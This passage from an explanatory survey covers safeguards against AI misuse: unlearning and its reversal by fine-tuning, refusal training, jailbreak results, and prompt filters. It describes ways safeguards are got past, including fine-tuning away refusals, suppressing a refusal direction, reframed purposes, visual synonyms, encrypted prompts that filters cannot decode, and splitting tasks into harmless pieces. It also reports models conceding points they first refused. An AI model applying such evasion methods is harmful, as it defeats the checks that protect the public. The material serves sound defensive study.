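Circuit breaking had the best overall balance between lowering the WMDP score and preserving other abilities. It also resisted the prompt attacks well, but tampering brought the WMDP score nearly back to its original level. Tampering completely reversed the effect of ELM, another unlearning method.

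The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. A model could hardly have learned the answers to a wide-ranging biology exam from so little text, so it must already have had most of the knowledge.

A developer could also tamper with a hosted model by fine-tuning it, to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might recover, even if users will never have the weights. In tests by Che and colleagues, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 model versions. It also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK's AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65.

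### Training against tampering

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, held up best in the comparison. It repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model's weights so that the simulated attack gains little. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's WMDP score by more than 10 points. But the model often struggled to write fluent text, as its conversation score of 1.2 suggests, so Che and colleagues do not consider its durability remarkable. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's own developers found it vulnerable to a common form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small number of weights.

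Simulating attacks takes a lot of computing. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a cheaper method that starts from a diagnosis of why unlearning is fragile. Ordinary unlearning can leave the weights at a point where the model seems ignorant but a small change in almost any direction would bring the knowledge back. The cheaper method looks for weights θ that minimise

max L(θ + δ) over all small changes δ

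where L is the unlearning loss. The model must then seem ignorant even after the most damaging small change to its weights. Its developers report that it matches TAR's resistance with far less computing.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives another explanation for why fine-tuning can undo unlearning. Existing methods mostly change the largest patterns in a model's activations, and fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. The smaller patterns change less during fine-tuning, so the paper's method, MCU, changes them too. After Deeb and Roger's retraining test, models treated with MCU had markedly lower accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions than models treated with earlier methods.

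Claims like these depend on how hard the testers try. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) fine-tuned several well-known unlearned models on WMDP biology material. None prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates (the learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights). The paper came out about three months before MCU, which may do better.

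Other researchers try to make released weights resist later training on forbidden material, as in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026). Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

If the old weights still hold the knowledge, a developer can train new ones by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this method to show why changing a model's outputs is not enough to remove knowledge.

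Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model, on Korean text as well as English. Judged by its outputs, it had forgotten Korean. But when both models were retrained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

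A developer would not normally have a model that had never seen the dangerous material. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher, and the fresh student still relearned the material much more slowly than the teacher did. The student copies the teacher's behavior but not the weights that hold the hidden knowledge.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

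θ′ = (1 − m)θ + mβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and m sets how much of the original to replace. With m = 0 nothing changes, and with m = 1 only noise remains. More damage removes more hidden knowledge but takes more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as perfect data filtering and took 60% to 80% as much computing as retraining.

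For a large model, even 60% of the cost of retraining would be expensive. But many developers already distil their large models into cheaper ones, and they could apply unlearning to the teacher first at little extra cost. They would also need to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, far less than a data filter requires. The main experiments used models of around 100 million parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on models as large as those in current products.

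A student model trained by distillation can only be as good as its teacher. In an experiment on removing multiplication and division, the teacher's accuracy on addition and subtraction was only 62% after unlearning with RMU, compared with 80% after another unlearning method. The unlearning was also less durable when the RMU model was distilled than when the other was.

### Removable parts

A developer who plans ahead can try to keep dangerous knowledge in one part of the network from the start. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a method called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small share of the weights in each layer for the unwanted subject. Training treats text in three ways:

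- Text that a classifier confidently labels as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that it confidently labels as harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off.
- Uncertain text passes through the whole model and can change any weight.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the model has already learned to work without them.

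Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology in this way. They then fine-tuned it on biology articles until it predicted such text as well as a model trained normally. This took 13 million tokens after RMU and 92 million after either removing parts of the model or strict data filtering, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Removable parts were therefore no more durable than strict filtering, and they slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

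Gradient masking copes better than data filtering with mistakes in the labels. In a test with English and Spanish stories, a model trained on filtered data learned Spanish quickly when even a little Spanish text slipped through. With gradient masking, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the weights that already handled Spanish, so the developer later deleted much of what the model had learned from it. The share of this learning that leaked into the rest of the network fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

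*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks called experts. The method trains a set of target experts on hazardous text and blocks the router from using them on general text. The original experts have to handle general text on their own, and the hazardous knowledge they held is supposed to decay. The developer can then remove the target experts. But the method freezes the parts of the model that all tokens share, so any hazardous knowledge stored there could remain.

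### Who can recover the knowledge?

RMU, circuit breaking and similar methods mostly hide a model's knowledge. Distilling the model into fresh weights, or training it so that the knowledge is stored in parts that can be deleted, comes closer to removing it, but so far this has been shown mainly in small models.

Against users who can only send prompts, hiding knowledge well can be almost as effective as removing it. The best prompt attack in Che and colleagues' comparison raised the circuit-broken model's score by only two points. But the tests with longer conversations show that a fixed set of prompts can miss a lot. A developer who relies on unlearning in a hosted service still needs to red-team the model, because a low WMDP score cannot show that the model lacks the ability.

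A customer who fine-tunes a model could bring back hidden knowledge, but Li and colleagues point out that the developer can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model.

Whether knowledge is hidden or removed matters most when an adversary has the model's weights. A few minutes of fine-tuning can recover hidden knowledge, and Deeb and Roger's test shows that the training examples need not contain the facts the adversary wants. If the knowledge has been removed, the adversary has to find those facts elsewhere and teach them to the model, as with a model trained on filtered data.

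## How much misuse does refusal training prevent?

Data removal and unlearning target a few dangerous subjects. Refusal training covers almost everything else a developer forbids, such as help with fraud or stalking, including help that draws on detailed knowledge the model needs to be useful.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers usually start by fine-tuning the chatbot to imitate good answers to a range of requests, including refusals of harmful ones. People or another model write these answers. In the next stage, preference training, raters compare answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter method that skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Anthropic's Constitutional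 AI uses an AI system, working from written principles, to supply many of the ratings.

All these methods train the chatbot on examples or scores without showing it the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some unsafe answers and some needless refusals to this, since the model has to infer the rules. OpenAI's alternative is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The developer gives such a model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model that can see the policy filters out bad examples. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the policy.

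OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained in this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests.

The method seems to work less well when a small model learns from a larger model's reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters this way and found that they kept some of their old unsafe behaviour. The models were also inconsistent, as many harmful prompts that produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced mostly safe answers over eight tries. Choosing the answer whose internal activity least resembled the original model's cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered mathematics scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%.

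### From refusing requests to limiting answers

A model that decides whether to refuse by looking for bad intent can give different answers to the same question. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

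OpenAI therefore changed the training for GPT-5 to focus on what the answer contains. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer. In reinforcement learning, each answer receives the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. To take invented numbers, a detailed and dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a refusal that explains itself and offers a useful alternative might earn 0.5. Helpfulness can't make up for a serious violation, but the model gains by being as useful as the policy permits.

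Yuan and colleagues compared safe completions with refusal training by training two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method, then testing them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to openly malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because they explained risks and offered alternatives. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

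GPT-5 scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 for safety on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The controlled version did slightly worse than its counterpart on malicious requests about illegal activity, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to less serious failures. A policy that permits general guidance also gives users more material to work with, and these tests did not measure what someone could assemble from many permitted answers. To avoid loosening the limits, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse and changes only the wording of the refusal, adding explanations and alternatives.

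### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changed how an answer began. They took harmful answers and compared, one token at a time, what a safety-trained model and its untrained base version would have predicted next:

Dₖ = KL(π_trained(· | x, y₍₁…ₖ₋₁₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍₁…ₖ₋₁₎))

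Here x is the request, y₍₁…ₖ₋₁₎ is the answer before token k, and π gives the probability of each possible next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and increases as their predictions diverge. In Llama and Gemma models, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

The opening words of an answer had a large effect on the rest. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with an apology and "I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The safety-trained models continued with harmful content more than half the time once an answer contained several harmful tokens.

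Ordinary training gives a model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one. Qi and colleagues therefore added training examples that start harmfully and turn into refusals, which made the model more resistant to several kinds of attack.

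Later methods act further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that introduces the training examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, the staged version suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, and proposes using them to trigger a refusal at any point. So shallow refusals result from particular training methods, and developers can improve on them. Outsiders can't make these measurements on closed models, so they have to rely on how the models behave.

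### A single control

The other weakness is in the model's activations, the values it computes as it runs. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one pattern in these activations largely determined whether a chat model refused. Suppressing the pattern made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This requires the ability to alter the model while it runs, so the finding matters most for open-weight models.

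More recent work suggests that refusal has a more complicated structure but much the same weakness. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 kinds of refusal in three open models, including refusals of hate speech, of vague questions and of tasks the model can't perform. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Suppressing the safety direction left some of the other refusals intact, while suppressing a direction computed from all 11 kinds weakened refusals of every kind.

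Recognising a harmful request also appears to be separate from refusing it, so refusal training can fail even when recognition works. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, cites evidence that a jailbreak can suppress a refusal while the model still represents the request internally as harmful.

### Plain requests to current models

The leading models decline nearly all openly harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different outer safeguards. It gives results for single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic switched off its production classifiers for these tests. The table shows how often the response did not help with the harm.

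| Model | Through the API, no system prompt | On Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Claude.ai's system prompt, a set of instructions placed before each conversation, cut Fable 5.1's failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%. Businesses that reach the model through the API write their own instructions and may not get this benefit. Fable 5.1 refused almost no harmless requests in either setting.

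Many of the failures involved illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to decline the explicit request and then give practical details about something closely related, often while discouraging drug use. Anthropic graded these answers strictly, so the 5.33% includes some answers that another grader might accept as harm reduction.

On child safety, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single requests through the API, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations in which a simulated user worked towards a harmful goal. With the Claude.ai system prompt, the figure for conversations rose to 100%.

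### Requests for help with terrorism

A pilot study in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reported much worse results for the wider market. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each prompt asked for help with terrorism once, without a jailbreak or follow-up.

The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses they warned the user or began to refuse, then supplied the content anyway. About a third of all responses gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary web search would have found.

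When testers kept a request's technical content the same but changed its stated purpose from openly harmful to research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The study counted all of these answers as failures. Some might be appropriate for a real researcher, but the model has no way to check who is asking.

Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests involving explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those involving operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. The article suggests that developers trained models to refuse the requests they expected.

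Results varied by model. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, while the sample also included two models whose refusals outsiders had deliberately removed. If the 57% average weights every model equally, excluding those two would raise it to about 61%. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Still, the worst result may matter more than the average, because a malicious user can pick the most compliant model.

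### When the user keeps trying

Models refuse less often when someone is trying to get past their refusals. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts written to defeat earlier models, which makes those models look worse by comparison. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker not used in training.

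A refusal rate of 91.5% would not stop a persistent attacker for long. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also runs a harder test in which the attacker responds to the model's answers and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better on this test than earlier models.

Progress between releases is uneven. OpenAI found that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 resisted known jailbreaks better than its predecessor, while the faster "instant" version scored worse, partly because of grading errors.

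Outside testers had very little success against Fable 5.1 with its other safeguards running. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on cyberattack tasks without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they got one, but a weaker second model supplied the critical parts. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information on two of 200 queries. These results can't be credited to refusal training, because classifiers were also checking the traffic.

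### Fine-tuning

A small amount of further training can undo refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured how often it gave harmful answers:

| Training steps | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

By contrast, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning did not fully restore the biology knowledge missing from the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Those models had to learn facts, whereas a model with refusal training already has the knowledge and only has to stop refusing. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of the answer most, as one would expect if safety training had mostly affected those tokens. Limiting how far fine-tuning could change them reduced the damage, but anyone with the weights can leave out that limit.

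Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, so a company that adapts a chatbot for customer service would need to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

Deliberately removing a model's refusals is cheap. According to CTC Sentinel, ten examples and a few dollars were once enough to remove a commercial model's safety behaviour through its developer's own fine-tuning service, and less than $200 was enough to reduce refusals in a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1%. Open models with the refusals already removed are as easy to download as the originals.

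### What the model can do that a filter can't

A separate classifier can read a whole conversation, but it usually has only a few options, such as allowing or blocking the whole answer, while the model can write a different one. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 helped with the legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but declined to produce the posting schedule or the made-up account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

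The model can also take the user's purpose into account. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations that reveal an intention to cause violence or self-harm only when read as a whole, and found large gains over earlier models. OpenAI has also trained Astra to apply stricter limits to accounts that it considers high-risk, so information about a user can affect the answer itself.

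These abilities matter more as models carry out long tasks with software tools. The harm may come from an action, such as sending a message or running a program, and the action's purpose may become clear only after many harmless steps. The model chooses each action and can stop before the harmful one. OpenAI now grades the actions as well as the final reply, and says Astra is better than its predecessor at recognising harm in such tasks.

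But a model that uses context can be misled by it, because much of the context comes from the user, who can invent it. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established the user's intent, or gave in on a point it had earlier refused. It was also somewhat more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

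### Main protection or mere friction?

The case for refusal training depends on its effect on people who ask once or twice and give up. In the terrorism pilot, the two models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests, so the other models' refusals evidently prevent many harmful answers. Refusal training also needs no second model to check each request. Because it is part of the weights, an open model that someone downloads and runs unchanged can still refuse requests, whereas the user would have to choose to install a classifier.

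On the other hand, getting past a refusal may take very little effort. In the same pilot, stating a different purpose more than doubled compliance, and someone refused by one model can try another. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI provided operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that existing safeguards have not stopped people from using AI in serious violence. But the count can't include people who gave up after a refusal, so it is a poor basis for estimating how much violence refusals prevent.

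The argument that refusal training prevents a lot of misuse is stronger for casual misuse. Many harmful requests are probably impulsive, and a model that declines 99% of them removes most of the easy help. Refusals only slow down a determined user, and they prevent the least misuse when a single answer is enough to do the harm.

Developers don't rely on refusals alone where a single determined user could do the most damage. OpenAI combines refusals with classifiers and later review of suspicious accounts. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and therefore the same refusal training. Safeguards around the model keep the public from getting the advanced biology and hacking help available to vetted Mythos users.

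## What can a check on the prompt catch?

A prompt check may be a list of forbidden words, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model that applies a written policy. All three use only the user's input.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and written policies

A word list blocks any prompt that contains a listed term. OpenAI kept several such lists for DALL·E 3 and expanded the one for public figures after early trials.

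A trained classifier can score prompts, as data filters score documents and images. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the AI company Reflection. Reflection kept the first 18 layers of a 32-layer language model, because activations at layer 18 predicted harmful content better than those at the final layer, and trained the shortened model on about 167,000 records of conversations. The classifier reads a request once and gives 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. Reflection designed it to review logged conversations, but it can also score a request before a model answers.

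A language model can also apply rules that the developer writes in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a policy and a message as input and reason about whether the message breaks the policy.

The table shows how each of the three checks would probably treat three requests to a hypothetical service that forbids any help with baking chocolate cake.

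| Request | Word list containing "cake" | Trained classifier | Language model with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "Give me a recipe for chocolate cake" | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Ambiguous: "How do I melt chocolate evenly?" | Allows it | Gives a middling score, so the threshold decides | Follows the policy's rule on partial help, if there is one |
| Disguised: "Write a scene where a chef teaches the brown birthday dessert, with exact amounts" | Allows it | May allow it if the training examples had no similar disguise | Blocks it if it works out which dessert is meant |

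The word list would also block someone who asks where to buy a cake tin. The ambiguous request is a problem for every kind of check, because a person making hot chocolate and a person baking the forbidden cake would type the same words. Even people disagree about where to draw the line. Reflection used a panel of language models to label part of its training data, and the panel agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on only 88% of requests.

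A prompt check takes little computing and runs before the service has used any to generate an answer or a picture. Developers can also update it quickly. Adding a word to a list takes minutes, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that developers can change the written policy as needed. Updating a trained classifier requires new examples and more training, but running it takes less computing. The other models that Ovalle and colleagues tested used about 2 to 14 times as much computing per item as Reflection's, partly because most of them had to read a long policy and write out a verdict. According to TechInformed, OpenAI warns that the computing and time its policy-reading models need can make them impractical for checking all traffic.

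### Accuracy on text

Developers often summarise a guard model's accuracy with a figure called F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful items that it flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A guard with 90% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of about 85%. Small guards do well on this measure. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports average scores on seven public benchmarks of 90.9% for a prompt guard with 0.8 billion parameters and 92.1% for one with 4 billion. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports 87.7% for a guard with only 0.3 billion parameters, which responded up to 16.6 times faster than guards built on language models.

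Guards with similar F1 scores can catch very different shares of harmful requests once the operator limits false positives. On Reflection's own benchmark, its classifier and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same F1 on requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Reflection's classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Ovalle and colleagues explain that a reasoning model tends to give verdicts with near-total confidence, so raising the threshold discards many correct verdicts along with the false alarms.

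Reflection's classifier was weaker on some of the most dangerous subjects, such as chemical weapons, where it caught 61.1% of requests at the same limit. A 5% limit on false positives may suit a team that reviews logs, but a service that blocked one in 20 legitimate requests would lose a lot of users. Guards also differ widely in how often they flag harmless text. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.8% of harmless test items, against 17.8% to 29.2% for three other public guards, but Llama Guard 4's F1 in English was 13 to 15 points below that of the paper's own 4-billion-parameter guard.

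### Requests that the model would answer

A guard adds nothing when it catches a request the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore measures how well guards catch the requests a model does answer.

Karne produced three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, with the same aim but indirect, direct or blunt wording. In eight tries at each version, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt ones and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. For 344 requests, the model refused the blunt version but answered a softer one, and two automated graders agreed that 297 of these had produced at least one harmful answer to the original question.

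Karne then set four guards to flag 1% of ordinary prompts:

| Guard | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged, among those the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 55% |

The guards seem to share the model's weakness of treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne altered Qwen3Guard's activations to resemble those for blunt wording, without changing the text. The guard then flagged all the indirect requests that the model had answered, up from 26%. A similar change calculated only from harmless requests raised the figure to 96%, so the guard was reacting largely to style.

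Retraining made the guard much better at catching indirect requests. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 98% of the held-out harmful indirect requests that the model would answer, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless examples in the same three wordings to the training data cut those false positives to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of those harmful requests. However, it became more likely to flag harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The experiments covered only single requests in English.

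### Prompt blocking and rewriting for images

An image service can block a prompt or rewrite it. For DALL·E 3, ChatGPT replaced the names of public figures with general descriptions, so a named basketball star became "a professional basketball player". Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes similar rewriting, which the company applied by default to all DALL·E 3 requests on its cloud service.

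Rewriting the prompt does not guarantee a safe picture. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a public figure even after ChatGPT had removed the person's name from the prompt. OpenAI added refusals, a longer word list and a check on the finished picture. It then tested 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, later checks stopped another 29.0%, and about 0.7% still produced a public figure.

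Users can also get around a prompt check with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, which are harmless words for something that looks like the forbidden subject. For example, "brown birthday dessert" is a visual synonym for chocolate cake.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports separate results for the check on the prompt and the check on the picture. OpenAI let the model generate pictures from adversarial prompts, picked out the pictures that broke OpenAI's rules, and counted how many each check would have stopped. The "thinking" version of the model reasons before it generates a picture.

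| Version | Pictures that broke the rules | Of these, caught by the prompt check | Caught by the prompt check but missed by the picture check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 77.2% | 8.8% |
| Thinking | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) | 47.8% | 10.6% |

OpenAI trained the thinking version to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so it produced fewer forbidden pictures. This training may also explain why the prompt check caught a smaller share of them. If the model had already made the easily recognised requests safe, the rest would be harder for the prompt check too, much as in Karne's tests on text.

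A language model that refuses requests before they reach the generator also works as a prompt check. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that adding such refusals to the other checks reduced unsafe results on red-teamers' prompts from 4.5% to 2.9%. But the service then refused 14.4% of acceptable requests, up from 5.9%.

### Innocent words and harmful pictures

An image model has to fill in many details that the prompt leaves out, whereas a text model's answer usually stays close to the question. Early versions of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, including one about a picnic in a park, most noticeably in pictures of women. A prompt check can't prevent this without blocking innocent prompts. OpenAI instead used a classifier to detect such pictures and had the model generate them again while steering it away from sexual content.

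Some prompts that look innocent are deliberate attempts to get forbidden pictures. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) reports that the British security company Mindgard slightly altered a popular joke prompt and got sexualised and graphically violent pictures from ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had acted on the findings.

The harm can also lie in a photograph the user uploads. A request to change someone's clothes could come from a shopper or from someone who wants to humiliate a classmate, and the words alone may not show which. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it compared uploads with known abuse images and did not allow users to edit realistic photographs of children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, its classifier recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children, and it was right about 80% of the pictures it labelled that way. For Images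 2.5, OpenAI also analyses the photograph and the prompt together to look for malicious edits, but it gives no separate accuracy figure for this check.

### When the model can decode more than the filter

A prompt filter has to use much less compute than the model it protects, or it loses its main advantage. But a filter with less compute may fail to decode a message that the model can decode. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that in some cases no such filter can work.

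One theorem states that for any program G that writes a wide variety of harmless prompts, there is a language model M′ and a second program G′, about as fast as G, whose prompts can make M′ produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish the prompts of G′ from those of G.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers. The main example asks for

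r^(2ᵗ) mod n, where n = p × q

Here p and q are secret prime numbers, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to start with r and square t times in a row. Whoever chose the primes can first replace the huge exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

If p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, the setter only has to work out 2⁴ = 16. The solver reaches the same answer after ten squarings. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a far larger t.

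In the proof, G′ encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model picks each word partly at random, so G′ can hide the message by using it in place of the random numbers. M′ recovers the message, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

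The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that any commercial model is like this. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that M′ may behave in a contrived way, since its design includes the procedure for finding and solving the puzzle, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They also prove stronger versions, in which even a filter with more computing power than the model fails, but these require a model that cooperates with malicious users through a secret or public key.

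The main theorem does not cover a filter that uses as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues question the point of such a filter, because a developer who trusted it could use it in place of the model. The theorem also does not apply to probes, which read the model's activations.

A weaker form of the problem occurs in practice. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attacks in which testers scattered a harmful question through a large amount of computer code and had the model put it back together. A filter would have to reassemble the question to recognise it. Filtering is still possible, but a filter that uses little compute may miss more of these attacks as models get better at following complicated instructions.

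### Splitting a task into harmless requests

Even a filter that interpreted every prompt perfectly could miss a harmful task if the user asked for it in pieces. In the cake example, one request might be about melting chocolate, another about sponge and a third about icing, each in a new conversation. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call these mosaic prompts. They write the forbidden result as

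w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permissible piece and S is the way the pieces fit together. Their examples include malicious software whose separate functions all have ordinary uses.

A more accurate classifier does not solve this, because no single prompt is harmful. Checking the answers as well doesn't help if they are harmless too, so an exchange classifier, or any other check that considers one exchange at a time, has the same limit.

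But the user has to know S, or learn it from the model or elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model could supply every letter of a forbidden text without telling the user anything new, because the user would already need to know the text to put the letters in order. Splitting is therefore more useful to an expert who wants to save time than to a novice who doesn't know what to ask. The risk may grow when a model's output goes to other software, which could assemble the pieces.

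Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A system that reviews an account's whole history could detect that someone had asked about chocolate, sponge and icing in one afternoon. It would still miss a user who spread the requests across several accounts or several companies' models.

### Why partial filters still help

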